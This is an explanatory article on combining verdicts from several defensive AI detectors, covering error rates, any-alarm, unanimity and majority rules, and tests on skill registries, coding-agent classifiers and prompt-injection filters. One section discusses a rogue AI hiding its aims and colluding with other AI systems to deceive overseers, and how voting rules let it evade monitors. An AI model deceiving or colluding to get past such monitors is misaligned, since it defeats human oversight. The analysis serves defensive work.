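# Combining the verdicts of several different defensive AI systems

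## What is being combined and how its errors are counted

A detector is a defensive AI system that examines an item that might be harmful, such as a file, a message or an action another program is about to take, and returns a verdict of alarm or no alarm, sometimes with a score. It may be a large language model, a small classifier trained for one job or a fixed set of hand-written rules. Operators of software registries, web browsers and coding agents now run several detectors on the same item. These detectors often come from different companies and work on different principles, and they often disagree. A combination rule is a fixed procedure for turning their verdicts into one decision. It may act on a single alarm, require some number of alarms, give more weight to the more reliable detectors, or pass all the verdicts to another model, called an arbiter, for a final ruling.

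### Where systems combine verdicts today

Malware scanning has worked this way for years. VirusTotal, an online service, runs an uploaded file through about seventy antivirus engines from other companies and reports how many flag it. It has since added language models that read code and explain what it does, and VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced another, which specializes in extensions for the Visual Studio Code editor, as a second opinion. In a case VirusTotal described in February 2026, no antivirus engine flagged an add-on named "Yahoo Finance", which contained almost no code, but the language model detected that its written instructions directed users to download and run a program from an untrusted source.

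That add-on was a "skill" for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on its user's computer and can execute commands there. Users download skills from a public registry, ClawHub. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how the registry vets them. VirusTotal checks the bundled files against known malware, a static analyser searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, and SkillSpector, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA, examines the skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. A language model then reads all three results, together with information about the skill's origin, and issues the registry's verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Among 67,453 skills, all three flagged only 468, and 81.9% of the skills with any flag were flagged by just one scanner. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the same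 registry, found disagreement on 23,702 of 61,990 listings.

A verdict can lead to a warning rather than a block. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, it said it would approve benign skills automatically, attach a warning to suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. It also warned that the scan was "not a silver bullet".

A second setting is filtering the text that goes into and comes out of a language model. These filters mainly target prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or document in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. SecurityWeek reports that Google's Chrome browser, which can now carry out tasks for its user, has a classifier that checks each page for such text and runs in parallel with the model that plans the steps of the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has filters on both input and output. According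 to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, a probe scans whatever the agent's tools return before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the content looks hostile, while a separate classifier judges the actions the agent proposes.

That second classifier belongs to the third setting, the approval of an agent's actions. Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention, and the classifier takes over most of the approvals. Chrome's counterpart is the User Alignment Critic, which Google describes as a separate model that vets each action before it reaches the browser. According to Google Cloud, the critic analyses only the proposed action's metadata and can veto the action. Because the critic doesn't see the web page itself, text planted there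 by an attacker has less chance to influence it. The user must also confirm purchases, messages and visits to banking sites.

### Unlike defenders as a check on a rogue AI

Combining verdicts has higher stakes in research on AI risk, where one fear is a rogue AI, a capable system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides the fact. A single overseer gives no protection if the rogue AI can fool it. But if several overseers differ in origin and design, a deception that works on one may fail on another. People can rely on the group without trusting any one overseer, as long as they believe the overseers will not all fail at once.

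Eric Drexler sets out the argument in detail in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), adapted from a report he wrote in 2019. He treats each AI system as a player that might collude with the others to deceive people, and asks which conditions make collusion fragile. Collusion becomes harder when there are more players, when they have different histories and opposed objectives, when they have few channels of communication, when each decision stands alone so that no player can repay a favour later, and when a single defector can ruin it. Drexler therefore recommends diverse critics, "any one of which might disrupt deceptive collusion". Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists similar checks and balances among its hopes, for the case where no single AI system would be safe on its own. The blog post *LessDoom* applies the idea to competing AI companies: a misaligned system would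 have to act without any of its rivals' systems noticing, or persuade them all to help.

The usual reply is that systems much cleverer than their overseers would see the purpose of the arrangement, and might do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, even if their aims differ. Drexler proposes withholding the information and communication channels they would need to strike a bargain. He argues for this from elementary game theory and does not test it. A more ordinary problem is that the overseers may have the same blind spots without colluding.

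Even if neither difficulty arises, the protection depends on the combination rule. Drexler's critics and the watchful rivals of *LessDoom* are effective only if one alarm is enough to stop the rogue system. If three overseers decide by majority vote, the rogue system needs to fool only two of them. The third is outvoted even if it detects the deception, so its diversity adds no protection in that case.

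Engineers tend to describe these arrangements in terms of permission, saying that every monitor must approve an action before it goes ahead. This is the same as the any-alarm rule, since one alarm stops the action. It is easy to mistake "unanimous approval" for the unanimity rule, under which the defenders step in only if every detector raises an alarm. If one detector in three objects to a payment, the any-alarm rule stops it and the unanimity rule lets it through.

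### Two kinds of error

If one alarm is enough to decide the verdict, a false alarm can make the verdict wrong. Two rates describe how often a detector errs. The missed-threat rate, m, is the share of real threats on which it raises no alarm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless items on which it raises one. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes them as conditional probabilities, with m as the probability of no alarm given an intrusion and f as the probability of an alarm given no intrusion. Both definitions also apply to a group of detectors under a combination rule.

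A detector can avoid all misses by raising an alarm on everything, or avoid all false alarms by never raising one. The difficulty, according to UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* course notes, is avoiding both at once. Many detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more threats through, and lowering it does the reverse. A single pair of figures for m and f therefore describes such a detector at one threshold.

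Claude Code's action classifier, for example, has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's figures, the first stage has a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls, which the full pipeline cuts to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so small a set, 17% is only about nine actions and could easily have come out several points higher or lower. The same pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. So m depends on which threats the testers chose, and a detector's published miss rate may be a poor guide to how it handles other kinds of threat.

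Neither rate gives the person who receives an alarm what they most want to know, which is how likely it is to be real. That is the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real threats. It depends on m and f and also on the base rate, b, the share of all examined items that are threats:

precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

The top line counts real alarms, and the bottom line adds the false ones.

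The base rate depends on what the defenders count as a threat. ClawHub's own automated review marked 206 of the 67,453 skills malicious (about 0.3%) and another 25,504 suspicious (about 38%). The released data include no human labels to confirm these verdicts. A scanner with fixed error rates would have much higher precision at finding the suspicious skills than the malicious ones. The base rate for novel attacks is a guess, and nobody has measured one for a rogue AI.

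### When threats are rare

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, by Stefan Axelsson (2000), works out the consequences for computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber all the sick. Most people guess much higher because they neglect the base rate, which is the fallacy in the title.

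Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Two records in every 100,000 are therefore hostile. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it detects a more plausible 70%, the share drops only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, which still sounds low, about 2% of the alarms are real even with perfect detection. The false-alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor for a detector of rare threats. Of the detectors Axelsson could find test results for, several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his scenario, though a few came close.

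His estimates were rough, as he admitted, and the detectors of 2000 are no longer in use, but the arithmetic still holds. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the problem persisted and that people in the field still lacked a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

Axelsson also worried that people who received many false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. In 2000 Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of power stations and paper mills. Coding agents have since provided some evidence. A permission prompt before every action amounts to a detector that alarms on nearly everything, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now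 the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of such prompts. Most of the approved actions were presumably safe. But in a test described by the developer site Hyrax, people reviewing dangerous commands stopped only 143 of 1,053. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

### An example with three detectors

Suppose that a company examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are hostile. It has three detectors, and each misses 10% of threats and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless events. These figures are illustrative. They describe no actual product, and they are round so that the effect of each combination rule is easy to follow. A single detector produces this on an average day:

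| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile events | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All events | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 90 threats and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. Improving its detection would hardly help the person reading the alarms, because precision would still be just under 1% even if it missed nothing. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so nearly half the alarms would be real. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a useless measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of events and miss every threat.

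The benefit of adding the other two detectors depends on whether the detectors err on the same events. Detectors are independent if one missing a real threat does not change the chance that another misses it, and the same holds for false alarms on harmless events. Of the ten threats that the first detector missed, an independent second detector would miss one on average, while a second detector with exactly the same blind spots would miss all ten, even though both would have the same m and f when measured alone.

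Errors made by language models from different companies are often far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that shared a developer or a base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors grow more alike as capability rises. Independence is therefore a poor default assumption for a panel of language models, although the 0.77 figure can't be applied directly to security because these studies used forecasts and test questions rather than threat verdicts.

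The ClawHub scanners look more promising because they work on different principles and, as Koc and colleagues report, their alarms overlap only slightly more than expected by chance. But there are no reliable labels to show which alarms were right, and the alarms don't include malicious skills that all three scanners passed.

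## Any-alarm escalation and its opposite, unanimity

A registry that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would block far more skills, including more of the malicious ones, than a registry that blocked only those flagged by all its scanners. If the scanners err independently, their individual error rates are enough to calculate both effects.

### The formulas for independent detectors

Take n detectors with missed-threat rates m₁ to mₙ and false-alarm rates f₁ to fₙ. Under the any-alarm rule, the group misses a threat only if every detector misses it. The chance that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate chances, so:

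group missed-threat rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

The group avoids a false alarm only if every detector stays silent about the harmless item, and each does so with probability 1 − f. So:

group false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

When the individual rates are small, this comes to slightly less than their sum.

Under unanimity the two patterns swap. A single miss makes the whole group miss, while a false alarm requires every detector to make the same mistake:

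group missed-threat rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − mₙ)

group false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

For the company in the earlier example, with 100 hostile events in a million each day and detectors with m = 10% and f = 1%, the formulas give these daily averages if the detectors are independent:

| | Threats missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
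| Two, any-alarm | 1 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Three, any-alarm | 0.1 | 29,698 | 0.3% |
| Two, unanimity | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| Three, unanimity | 27 | 1 | 99% |

With three detectors, the any-alarm rule misses one threat every ten days but produces about 29,700 false alarms a day. Unanimity produces about one false alarm a day but misses 27 threats a day, nearly three times as many as a single detector would.

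The returns also shrink quickly. Under the any-alarm rule, the second detector catches nine more threats a day and adds 9,899 false alarms, about 1,100 for each extra threat. The third catches 0.9 more and adds 9,800 false alarms, nearly 10,900 per extra threat. Each new detector has fewer misses left to correct, while the number of harmless events it can wrongly flag hardly changes. Returns shrink under unanimity too. Requiring a second detector to agree removes 9,899 false alarms but misses nine more threats, while requiring a third removes only 99 more false alarms and misses another eight threats.

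The exact figures depend on independence, but weaker bounds hold without it. An any-alarm group flags everything that any of its members flags, so on a given set of items it misses no more threats than the member that misses the fewest, and it raises at least as many false alarms as the member that raises the most. A unanimous group raises no more false alarms than the member that raises the fewest, and it misses at least as many threats as the member that misses the most.

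### Early tests on antivirus engines

Researchers at City University London tested the any-alarm rule on antivirus software in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009). They sent each of 1,599 malware samples, collected by a network of honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks), to 32 engines on VirusTotal every day for about a month. No engine caught every sample every time, though the best one missed 0.027% of its submissions. Of the 496 possible pairs, 91 missed nothing when an alarm from either engine counted.

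Only 163 pairs, about a third, did better than the best single engine, so someone who knew which engine was best could have done as well with it alone as with most pairs. But engines also got worse without warning. One stopped recognising 586 samples it had previously caught, probably because its maker had changed or withdrawn the signatures (the patterns an engine uses to recognise known malware). A second engine protects against such a lapse unless it has the same lapse on the same day.

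In a follow-up, *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues dropped the six worst engines, each of which had missed more than 10% of its submissions. No sensible administrator would choose those engines, and including them would have exaggerated the benefit of adding a second engine. Among the remaining engines, 80 of the 325 pairs and 1,353 of the 2,600 groups of three missed nothing. Any group of fifteen would have caught everything, because no sample got past more than fourteen engines on the same day. Bishop and colleagues also point out that using several engines shortens a user's exposure to new malware, since the user waits only for the fastest vendor to write a signature.

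These results probably overstate the variety of threats that the engines faced. The honeypots recorded 1,054 of the samples only once, but those samples fell into just 81 families when grouped by structure, so many were probably disguised copies of the same program. The data also contained only malware, which is a more serious gap and one that Bishop and colleagues acknowledge. With no harmless files to flag, the engines could not raise a false alarm, so the any-alarm rule appeared to have no drawback.

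*Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) reports VirusTotal results from up to 59 engines on harmless and malicious programs. In one test set, 9.4% of the harmless programs were flagged by at least one engine, and in another, 10.5% were. These were mostly isolated errors, and only 11 harmless programs were flagged by more than five engines.

The same results show that adding engines doesn't eliminate misses. At least one engine flagged 94.7% of the malware in the first set but only 80.5% in the second. Fifty-nine independent engines would together miss practically nothing, even if each missed half of all malware. But every engine missed the same samples, almost a fifth of the second set, so their errors must have overlapped heavily.

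### Tests with language models

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured both kinds of error on the same messages. Their test set held 500 attacks and 500 benign messages from a scenario in which several AI agents plan a trip together. The first detector checked messages for four text patterns, such as "ignore" followed by "instruction". The second looked for suspicious behaviour across a conversation, such as bursts of messages. The third was a language model, either Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3, both small enough to run on a laptop.

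The comparison covered four rules for combining three detectors: text patterns, a language model and a behaviour check. Any-alarm flagged a message if any detector raised an alarm. Unanimity, in this comparison, required only the text patterns and the language model to agree and left out the behaviour check. Majority required alarms from two of the three detectors. In the cascade, the two most reliable text patterns could flag a message on their own, and the language model decided every other case.

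| | Gemma 4: attacks caught | Gemma 4: false alarms | Qwen3: attacks caught | Qwen3: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 419 | 57 | 217 | 11 |
| Any-alarm | 419 | 84 | 276 | 58 |
| Unanimity | 130 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Majority | 158 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Cascade | 419 | 57 | 232 | 23 |

With Gemma 4, the any-alarm rule added 27 false alarms and caught no extra attacks, because Gemma had already caught every attack the other two detectors caught. A group of independent detectors with the same error rates would have missed about 57 attacks, but this group missed 81. Requiring unanimity discarded more than two-thirds of Gemma's catches because the text patterns recognised only the easy attacks.

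Qwen3 was more cautious, and the other detectors caught 59 attacks that it had missed but added 47 false alarms. The cascade fell in between, catching 15 more attacks than Qwen3 alone and raising 12 more false alarms. The benefit of the second and third detectors thus depended on the weaknesses of the first.

Lowering Qwen3's threshold worked better than adding detectors. Gosmar and Dahl chose the lower threshold using half of the messages and tested it on the other half, where it raised the share of attacks caught from 40% to 69% and the false-alarm rate from 1.6% to 4.1%. On the full set, the any-alarm rule had raised the share of attacks caught from 43% to 55% and the false-alarm rate from 2.2% to 11.6%. A second detector can therefore look more useful than it is when the first is badly tuned.

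The any-alarm rule worked better when Gosmar and Dahl tested it, without the language model, on a separate set of 100 longer conversations, half of them hostile. The text patterns caught 23 of the hostile conversations and the behaviour check caught 40, including all 27 that the patterns missed, so together they caught all 50. But the behaviour check also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless conversations, because it couldn't distinguish a customer who repeats a question from an attacker who keeps probing. Requiring both checks to agree would have removed all those false alarms but caught only 13 of the hostile conversations.

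All these messages were synthetic, and many of the benign ones in the main test contained the phrases the text patterns look for. The patterns would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic. Threats would also be much rarer there, so at the 11% false-alarm rate Gemma had on its own, false alarms would far outnumber real ones.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a similar combination on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting files or sending data to a website. A set of 170 hand-written rules checks each action first, and a block from the rules is final. For every other action, the language model DeepSeek-V3 gives a second verdict, and the harsher of the two stands. On 300 scenarios, this cut misses from 5.4% to 0.8% and raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%. Only 129 scenarios called for a block and 133 were safe, so these changes amount to six fewer misses and nine more false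 alarms.

The trade-off looked better on a broader set of 630 scenarios, which Yang wrote after fixing an earlier version of the rules. Misses fell from 6.4% to 0.3% and false alarms rose from 2.1% to 4.8%, which amounts to 21 fewer misses and five more false alarms. Yang had by then added rules for some of the scenarios that the system had failed, so the rules would probably miss more than 6.4% on unfamiliar actions, leaving more for the second opinion to correct.

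These two detectors' errors were close to independent. Alone, DeepSeek-V3 missed 2.3% of the dangerous actions in the smaller set and raised false alarms on 7.5% of the safe ones. The formulas predict that the pair would miss 0.1% and raise false alarms on 9.6%. Yang measured 0.8% and 9.0%. The 0.8% is a single missed action, so its difference from the predicted 0.1% means little.

Overall accuracy nevertheless fell from 95% to 88%, a net loss of 21 correct verdicts. Yang attributes this to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones, but false alarms on safe actions account for only nine of the 21. The rest must be actions that deserved a warning and received a harsher verdict, because the second opinion can't overturn a correct block. Neither m nor f counts that error, though the user would notice it.

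It helps to know which member of a group causes its false alarms. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) surrounds a chatbot with four checks, any of which can block the exchange. Three look in the user's messages for a harmful aim, a false claim of authority or gradual escalation, and the fourth reads the chatbot's reply. The system refused 8% of 120 harmless prompts that were worded to sound dangerous. Without the fourth check it refused only 2%, but attacks succeeded in 16% rather than 2% of the conversations in one test set, and in 32% rather than 14% in another. Each set had 50 conversations, so the fourth check, which caused most of the false alarms, had also stopped 16 attacks that the other three let through. Guida and colleagues use one language model for all four checks and warn that a single successful prompt injection could flip them all at once.

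### Five scanners on one marketplace

Outside the laboratory, the gap between the two rules can be much wider. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 agent skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. On one marketplace, Skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 12,004 of 62,219 skills, or 19.29%. Five scanners had all examined a smaller set of 27,111 skills, and only 33 of those, about 0.12%, were flagged by all five.

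The two percentages come from different sets of skills, and apparently from different numbers of scanners. The 19.29% seems to cover only the marketplace's own three scanners, since an analyser that Holzbauer and colleagues built on GPT-5.3 flagged more than 27% of the Skills.sh skills it read. In the smaller set, at least one of the five scanners flagged 8,402 skills, or 31%. The any-alarm rule would therefore have acted on about 250 times as many skills as a unanimity rule.

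Holzbauer and colleagues also apply the any-alarm rule across both scanners and skills, so that a repository counts as malicious if any scanner flags any skill in it. Under this rule, 46% of the repositories on Skills.sh count as malicious, as do 61% of those linked to skills with over 1,000 installations. Having more skills in a repository gives the scanners more chances to raise a false alarm, just as adding scanners does.

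Holzbauer and colleagues examined the code and documentation around flagged skills to see how many alarms deserved attention. A skill that uploads files looks suspicious in isolation, but much less so inside a project for making backups. They sampled cases that both Cisco's skill scanner and the GPT-5.3 analyser had rated as serious. A language model read excerpts from the surrounding repository in 2,887 cases, at about one US cent each, and 15 of them (0.52%) remained suspicious. Because the sample included only skills flagged by both tools, this percentage can't be used to estimate how many skills on the marketplace are malicious.

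If the model was right, agreement between two scanners was very weak evidence of malice. Two researchers reviewed a sample of 20 flagged repositories by hand, found 18 still online and judged all 18 benign. This is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if 10% of the repositories were malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also build a harmless-looking project around a malicious skill.

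### Escalation in stages

A second check, such as reading the repository, spares the defenders from blocking everything that any detector flags. In staged escalation, an alarm sends the item to a slower or more expensive examiner, and only that examiner can block it. Using that examiner only on flagged items can save a lot of time. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, the text patterns took less than a millisecond per message, while Gemma 4 took more than nine seconds on the same laptop.

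If the first stage has rates M and F, and the second check has rates m′ and f′ on the items that reach it, the whole system has:

missed-threat rate = 1 − (1 − M)(1 − m′)

false-alarm rate = F × f′

This is the unanimity rule applied to the two stages, even if the first stage is itself an any-alarm group. The overall missed-threat rate therefore cannot fall below m′, however many detectors the first stage contains.

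Suppose the company's three detectors pass every alarm to a second check that misses 10% of threats and wrongly confirms 1% of harmless events. False alarms drop from 29,698 to 297 a day, and nearly a quarter of the remaining alarms are real. But the system now misses about ten threats a day, as many as one detector did alone, compared with one every ten days before the second check was added. The 1% is also optimistic, because the harmless events that reach the second check have already triggered an alarm and are likely to be harder to tell from threats than ordinary ones.

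The figures given earlier for Claude Code's two-stage action classifier allow a rough estimate of both effects. The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the real oversteps that the first stage had caught, though the test set for that figure was very small.

A cascade can instead send only the items that raised no alarm to the next stage, which reduces misses rather than false alarms. In Gosmar and Dahl's cascade, two text patterns can flag a message immediately, and a language model examines the rest. With Gemma 4, the cascade exactly matched the results of the model alone and avoided 89 model calls in 1,000 messages. Yang's combination of rules and DeepSeek-V3 has the same structure, which is why it caught more and raised more false alarms.

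In a pilot on the 300 scenarios, Yang consulted the model only when the rules had issued a warning or asked for a review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses (roughly five of six) while adding only about 30% as many false alarms (roughly three instead of nine). The reduction stayed large because Yang counts a dangerous action that receives only a warning as a miss, and the rules had evidently warned about most of the actions they failed to block. The pilot could not catch dangerous actions that the rules had simply allowed, because those were never passed to the model, so a cascade like this depends on the first stage flagging uncertain cases.

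### When reviewers cannot clear the queue

The second check is often done by a person, whose time is limited. Under the any-alarm rule, the three detectors in the example send 29,798 alarms a day to review. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 124 people working eight-hour days without a break.

Suppose the company has 20 reviewers, who together can read 4,800 alarms a day and who overlook 10% of the threats they see. They pick alarms at random, and anything they don't reach goes through. Under the any-alarm rule, they read about 16% of the queue and stop about 14 threats a day. With a single detector, the queue is shorter and they stop about 39. Under unanimity, they can read every alarm and stop about 66. The any-alarm rule therefore stops the fewest threats, even though it flags nearly all of them. It would stop more than unanimity only if the team could read more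 than about 21,700 alarms a day, which would take about 90 reviewers.

The result depends on what happens to the unread alarms. If the company blocks those items until someone reads them, no threat gets through unread, but nearly 25,000 harmless events a day join a backlog that never clears. If it lets them through, there is no backlog, but most of the threats get through too. The any-alarm rule therefore needs a second rule for unread alarms, which determines the outcome in most cases once the queue is overloaded.

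A long queue probably also makes the reviewers less accurate. If they tired the way the people approving commands did in the earlier test, m′ would rise with the number of alarms, so a noisier first stage would cause more misses even among the alarms they had time to read.

Breakdowns can overload the queue even when no attacker is flooding it. When AgentTrust can't reach its language model, it requests a review instead of allowing the action. That is a safe choice for one action, but during a long outage every action that would normally go to the model would go to a person instead.

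Reviewers who can't read everything can start with the events that several detectors flagged, which will usually include a higher share of real threats, and leave the events that only one detector flagged until last.

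## Majority vote and other thresholds, and the effect of shared errors

The number of detectors that flag an event can determine whether defenders act on it, as well as how soon reviewers read it. Under a k-of-n rule, defenders act if at least k of the n detectors raise an alarm. The any-alarm rule sets k to 1, majority vote sets it just above half of n, and unanimity sets it to n.

### The formula for independent detectors

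Suppose that n independent detectors each raise an alarm on some kind of item with probability p. The chance that a particular set of i detectors raise alarms while the rest stay silent is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) such sets, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i detectors from n. Adding up every count that reaches the threshold gives the binomial formula:

chance that the group acts = C(n, k)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + C(n, k+1)pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + … + pⁿ

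For harmless items, p is f and the result is the group's false-alarm rate. For threats, p is 1 − m and the result is the share of threats that the group catches. With three detectors and a threshold of two, the formula simplifies to:

group missed-threat rate = 3m² − 2m³

group false-alarm rate = 3f² − 2f³

The company's three detectors, with m = 10% and f = 1%, would together miss 2.8% of threats and raise about 298 false alarms a day. The last two rows of this table show what happens if the company buys two more detectors with the same error rates:

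| | Threats missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1-of-3 (any-alarm) | 0.1 | 29,698 | 0.3% |
| 2-of-3 (majority) | 2.8 | 298 | 25% |
| 3-of-3 (unanimity) | 27 | 1 | 99% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.05 | 980 | 9% |
| 3-of-5 (majority) | 0.9 | 10 | 91% |

Unlike the any-alarm rule and unanimity, the 2-of-3 rule reduces both kinds of error compared with a single detector. Adding detectors can help further if the threshold is well chosen. Compared with the any-alarm rule on three detectors, a 2-of-5 rule misses fewer threats and raises about a thirtieth as many false alarms. These results depend on the detectors erring independently.

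### Why industrial plants often use 2-of-3

Industrial safety systems often use the 2-of-3 rule because both kinds of error can harm a plant. If the pressure in a chemical reactor climbs too high, the safety system should shut the process down, which engineers call a trip. A stuck sensor can prevent a necessary trip, and a sensor that wrongly reads high can cause a needless one, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

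A second sensor can reduce either missed shutdowns or needless ones, but not both. If either sensor can shut down the plant, one stuck sensor does no harm, but needless shutdowns become about twice as common. If both must agree, needless shutdowns become rare, but one stuck sensor disables the protection. With three sensors and a threshold of two, the plant can tolerate one sensor that is stuck or one that gives false alarms. Technicians can also remove a sensor for testing while the other two keep working.

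The arrangement suits sensors that all measure the same pressure, since every working sensor will register the danger. But defensive AI systems that work on different principles, such as a malware signature, a permission check and a language model, detect different things, so a given attack may trigger only one of them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for majority voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It assumes that each voter is right more than half the time (competence) and that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely (independence). If both assumptions hold, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows. If the voters are independent but each is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse.

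The theorem has to be applied separately to harmless items and to threats, because a detector can meet the competence premise on harmless items and fail it on threats. Almost any usable detector is right about most harmless items, but many miss more than half of the threats, and a majority vote then misses even more. If five independent detectors each catch 25% of threats, a majority vote catches only about 10%.

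A lower threshold can make such a group accurate. With many independent detectors, both error rates approach zero if the required share of alarms, k/n, is higher than f and lower than 1 − m. For example, sixty detectors that each catch 25% of threats and wrongly flag 1% of harmless items would raise about 15 alarms on a typical threat and usually one or none on a harmless item. A threshold of five alarms would keep both error rates well under 0.1%, while a majority vote would miss nearly every threat. This is why people who interpret VirusTotal reports often use a threshold of a few engines rather than half of them.

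### When the majority outvotes the one detector that sees the threat

Suppose a new kind of attack appears and only one of the company's three detectors can recognise it. That detector catches 90% of these attacks. The other two cannot distinguish them from harmless events, so each raises an alarm on only 1% of them. The any-alarm rule catches about 90% of the new attacks, and the 2-of-3 rule catches 1.8%. The company's overall miss rate would change little as long as such attacks were a small share of all threats.

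Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, describes an app that had been repackaged with malicious code for research. No antivirus scanner on VirusTotal flagged it until July 2019, when one of them, K7GW, identified it as a Trojan. A threshold of two or more scanners would still have let it through. Gosmar and Dahl's test showed a similar effect on a larger scale, with majority voting catching 158 attacks and Gemma 4 alone catching 419.

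The scanners on ClawHub provide a test with human judgements. *After the Party* examined 61,990 listings that a language model, a static analyser and VirusTotal had all checked. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446. Only the language model flagged 15,874 of them, and a 2-of-3 rule would discard all of those alarms.

To find out which alarms were right, two annotators experienced in software security judged 180 listings without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They decided that 69 deserved a flag, meaning that something specific about the listing called for human review. This is a broader category than malware. The sample included 100 listings that no scanner had flagged, which made it possible to estimate how much all three had missed.

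The language model caught 61.06% of flag-worthy listings, with a false-alarm rate of 18.72%. VirusTotal caught 25.11%, with a false-alarm rate of 15.46%, and the static analyser caught 21.67%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.62%. The catch rates are weighted to correct for the sampling. VirusTotal and the static analyser each caught fewer than half of the flag-worthy listings, so on those listings they failed Condorcet's competence premise that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

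The study did not measure the error rates of a majority vote, and it warned against treating one as the truth. But its figures limit how well a majority could have done. They imply that about 107 of the 276 cases in the underlying pool deserved a flag. The scanners together caught about 70 of these, and those 70 drew about 46 alarms beyond the first one each. If every extra alarm fell on a different case, 46 cases had at least two alarms. If the extra alarms came in pairs, only 23 did. The same reasoning applies to the listings that did not deserve a flag:

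| | Missed-threat rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 39% | 19% |
| VirusTotal | 75% | 15% |
| Static analyser | 78% | 5% |
| Any-alarm (calculated) | 35% | 31% |
| 2-of-3 (calculated range) | 57% to 79% | 4% to 8% |

Even at its best, a 2-of-3 vote would have missed far more than the language model did alone, though it would have raised fewer false alarms. These rates apply only to the pool of 276 cases, which is less than half a percent of the listings. The study kept only listings whose current files exactly matched an archived copy from March, so that people and scanners were judging the same thing. This excluded skills that developers had updated since then, and the scanners may perform differently on those.

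### Why a fixed threshold drifts

The right threshold also changes over time, as researchers who used VirusTotal to label Android apps discovered. Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020), in *Maat*, found no agreed way to turn the verdicts of about sixty scanners into one label. One team counted an app as malicious after one alarm, another after four, and a third only if half the scanners agreed. A fourth required two alarms from ten scanners it had picked by reputation.

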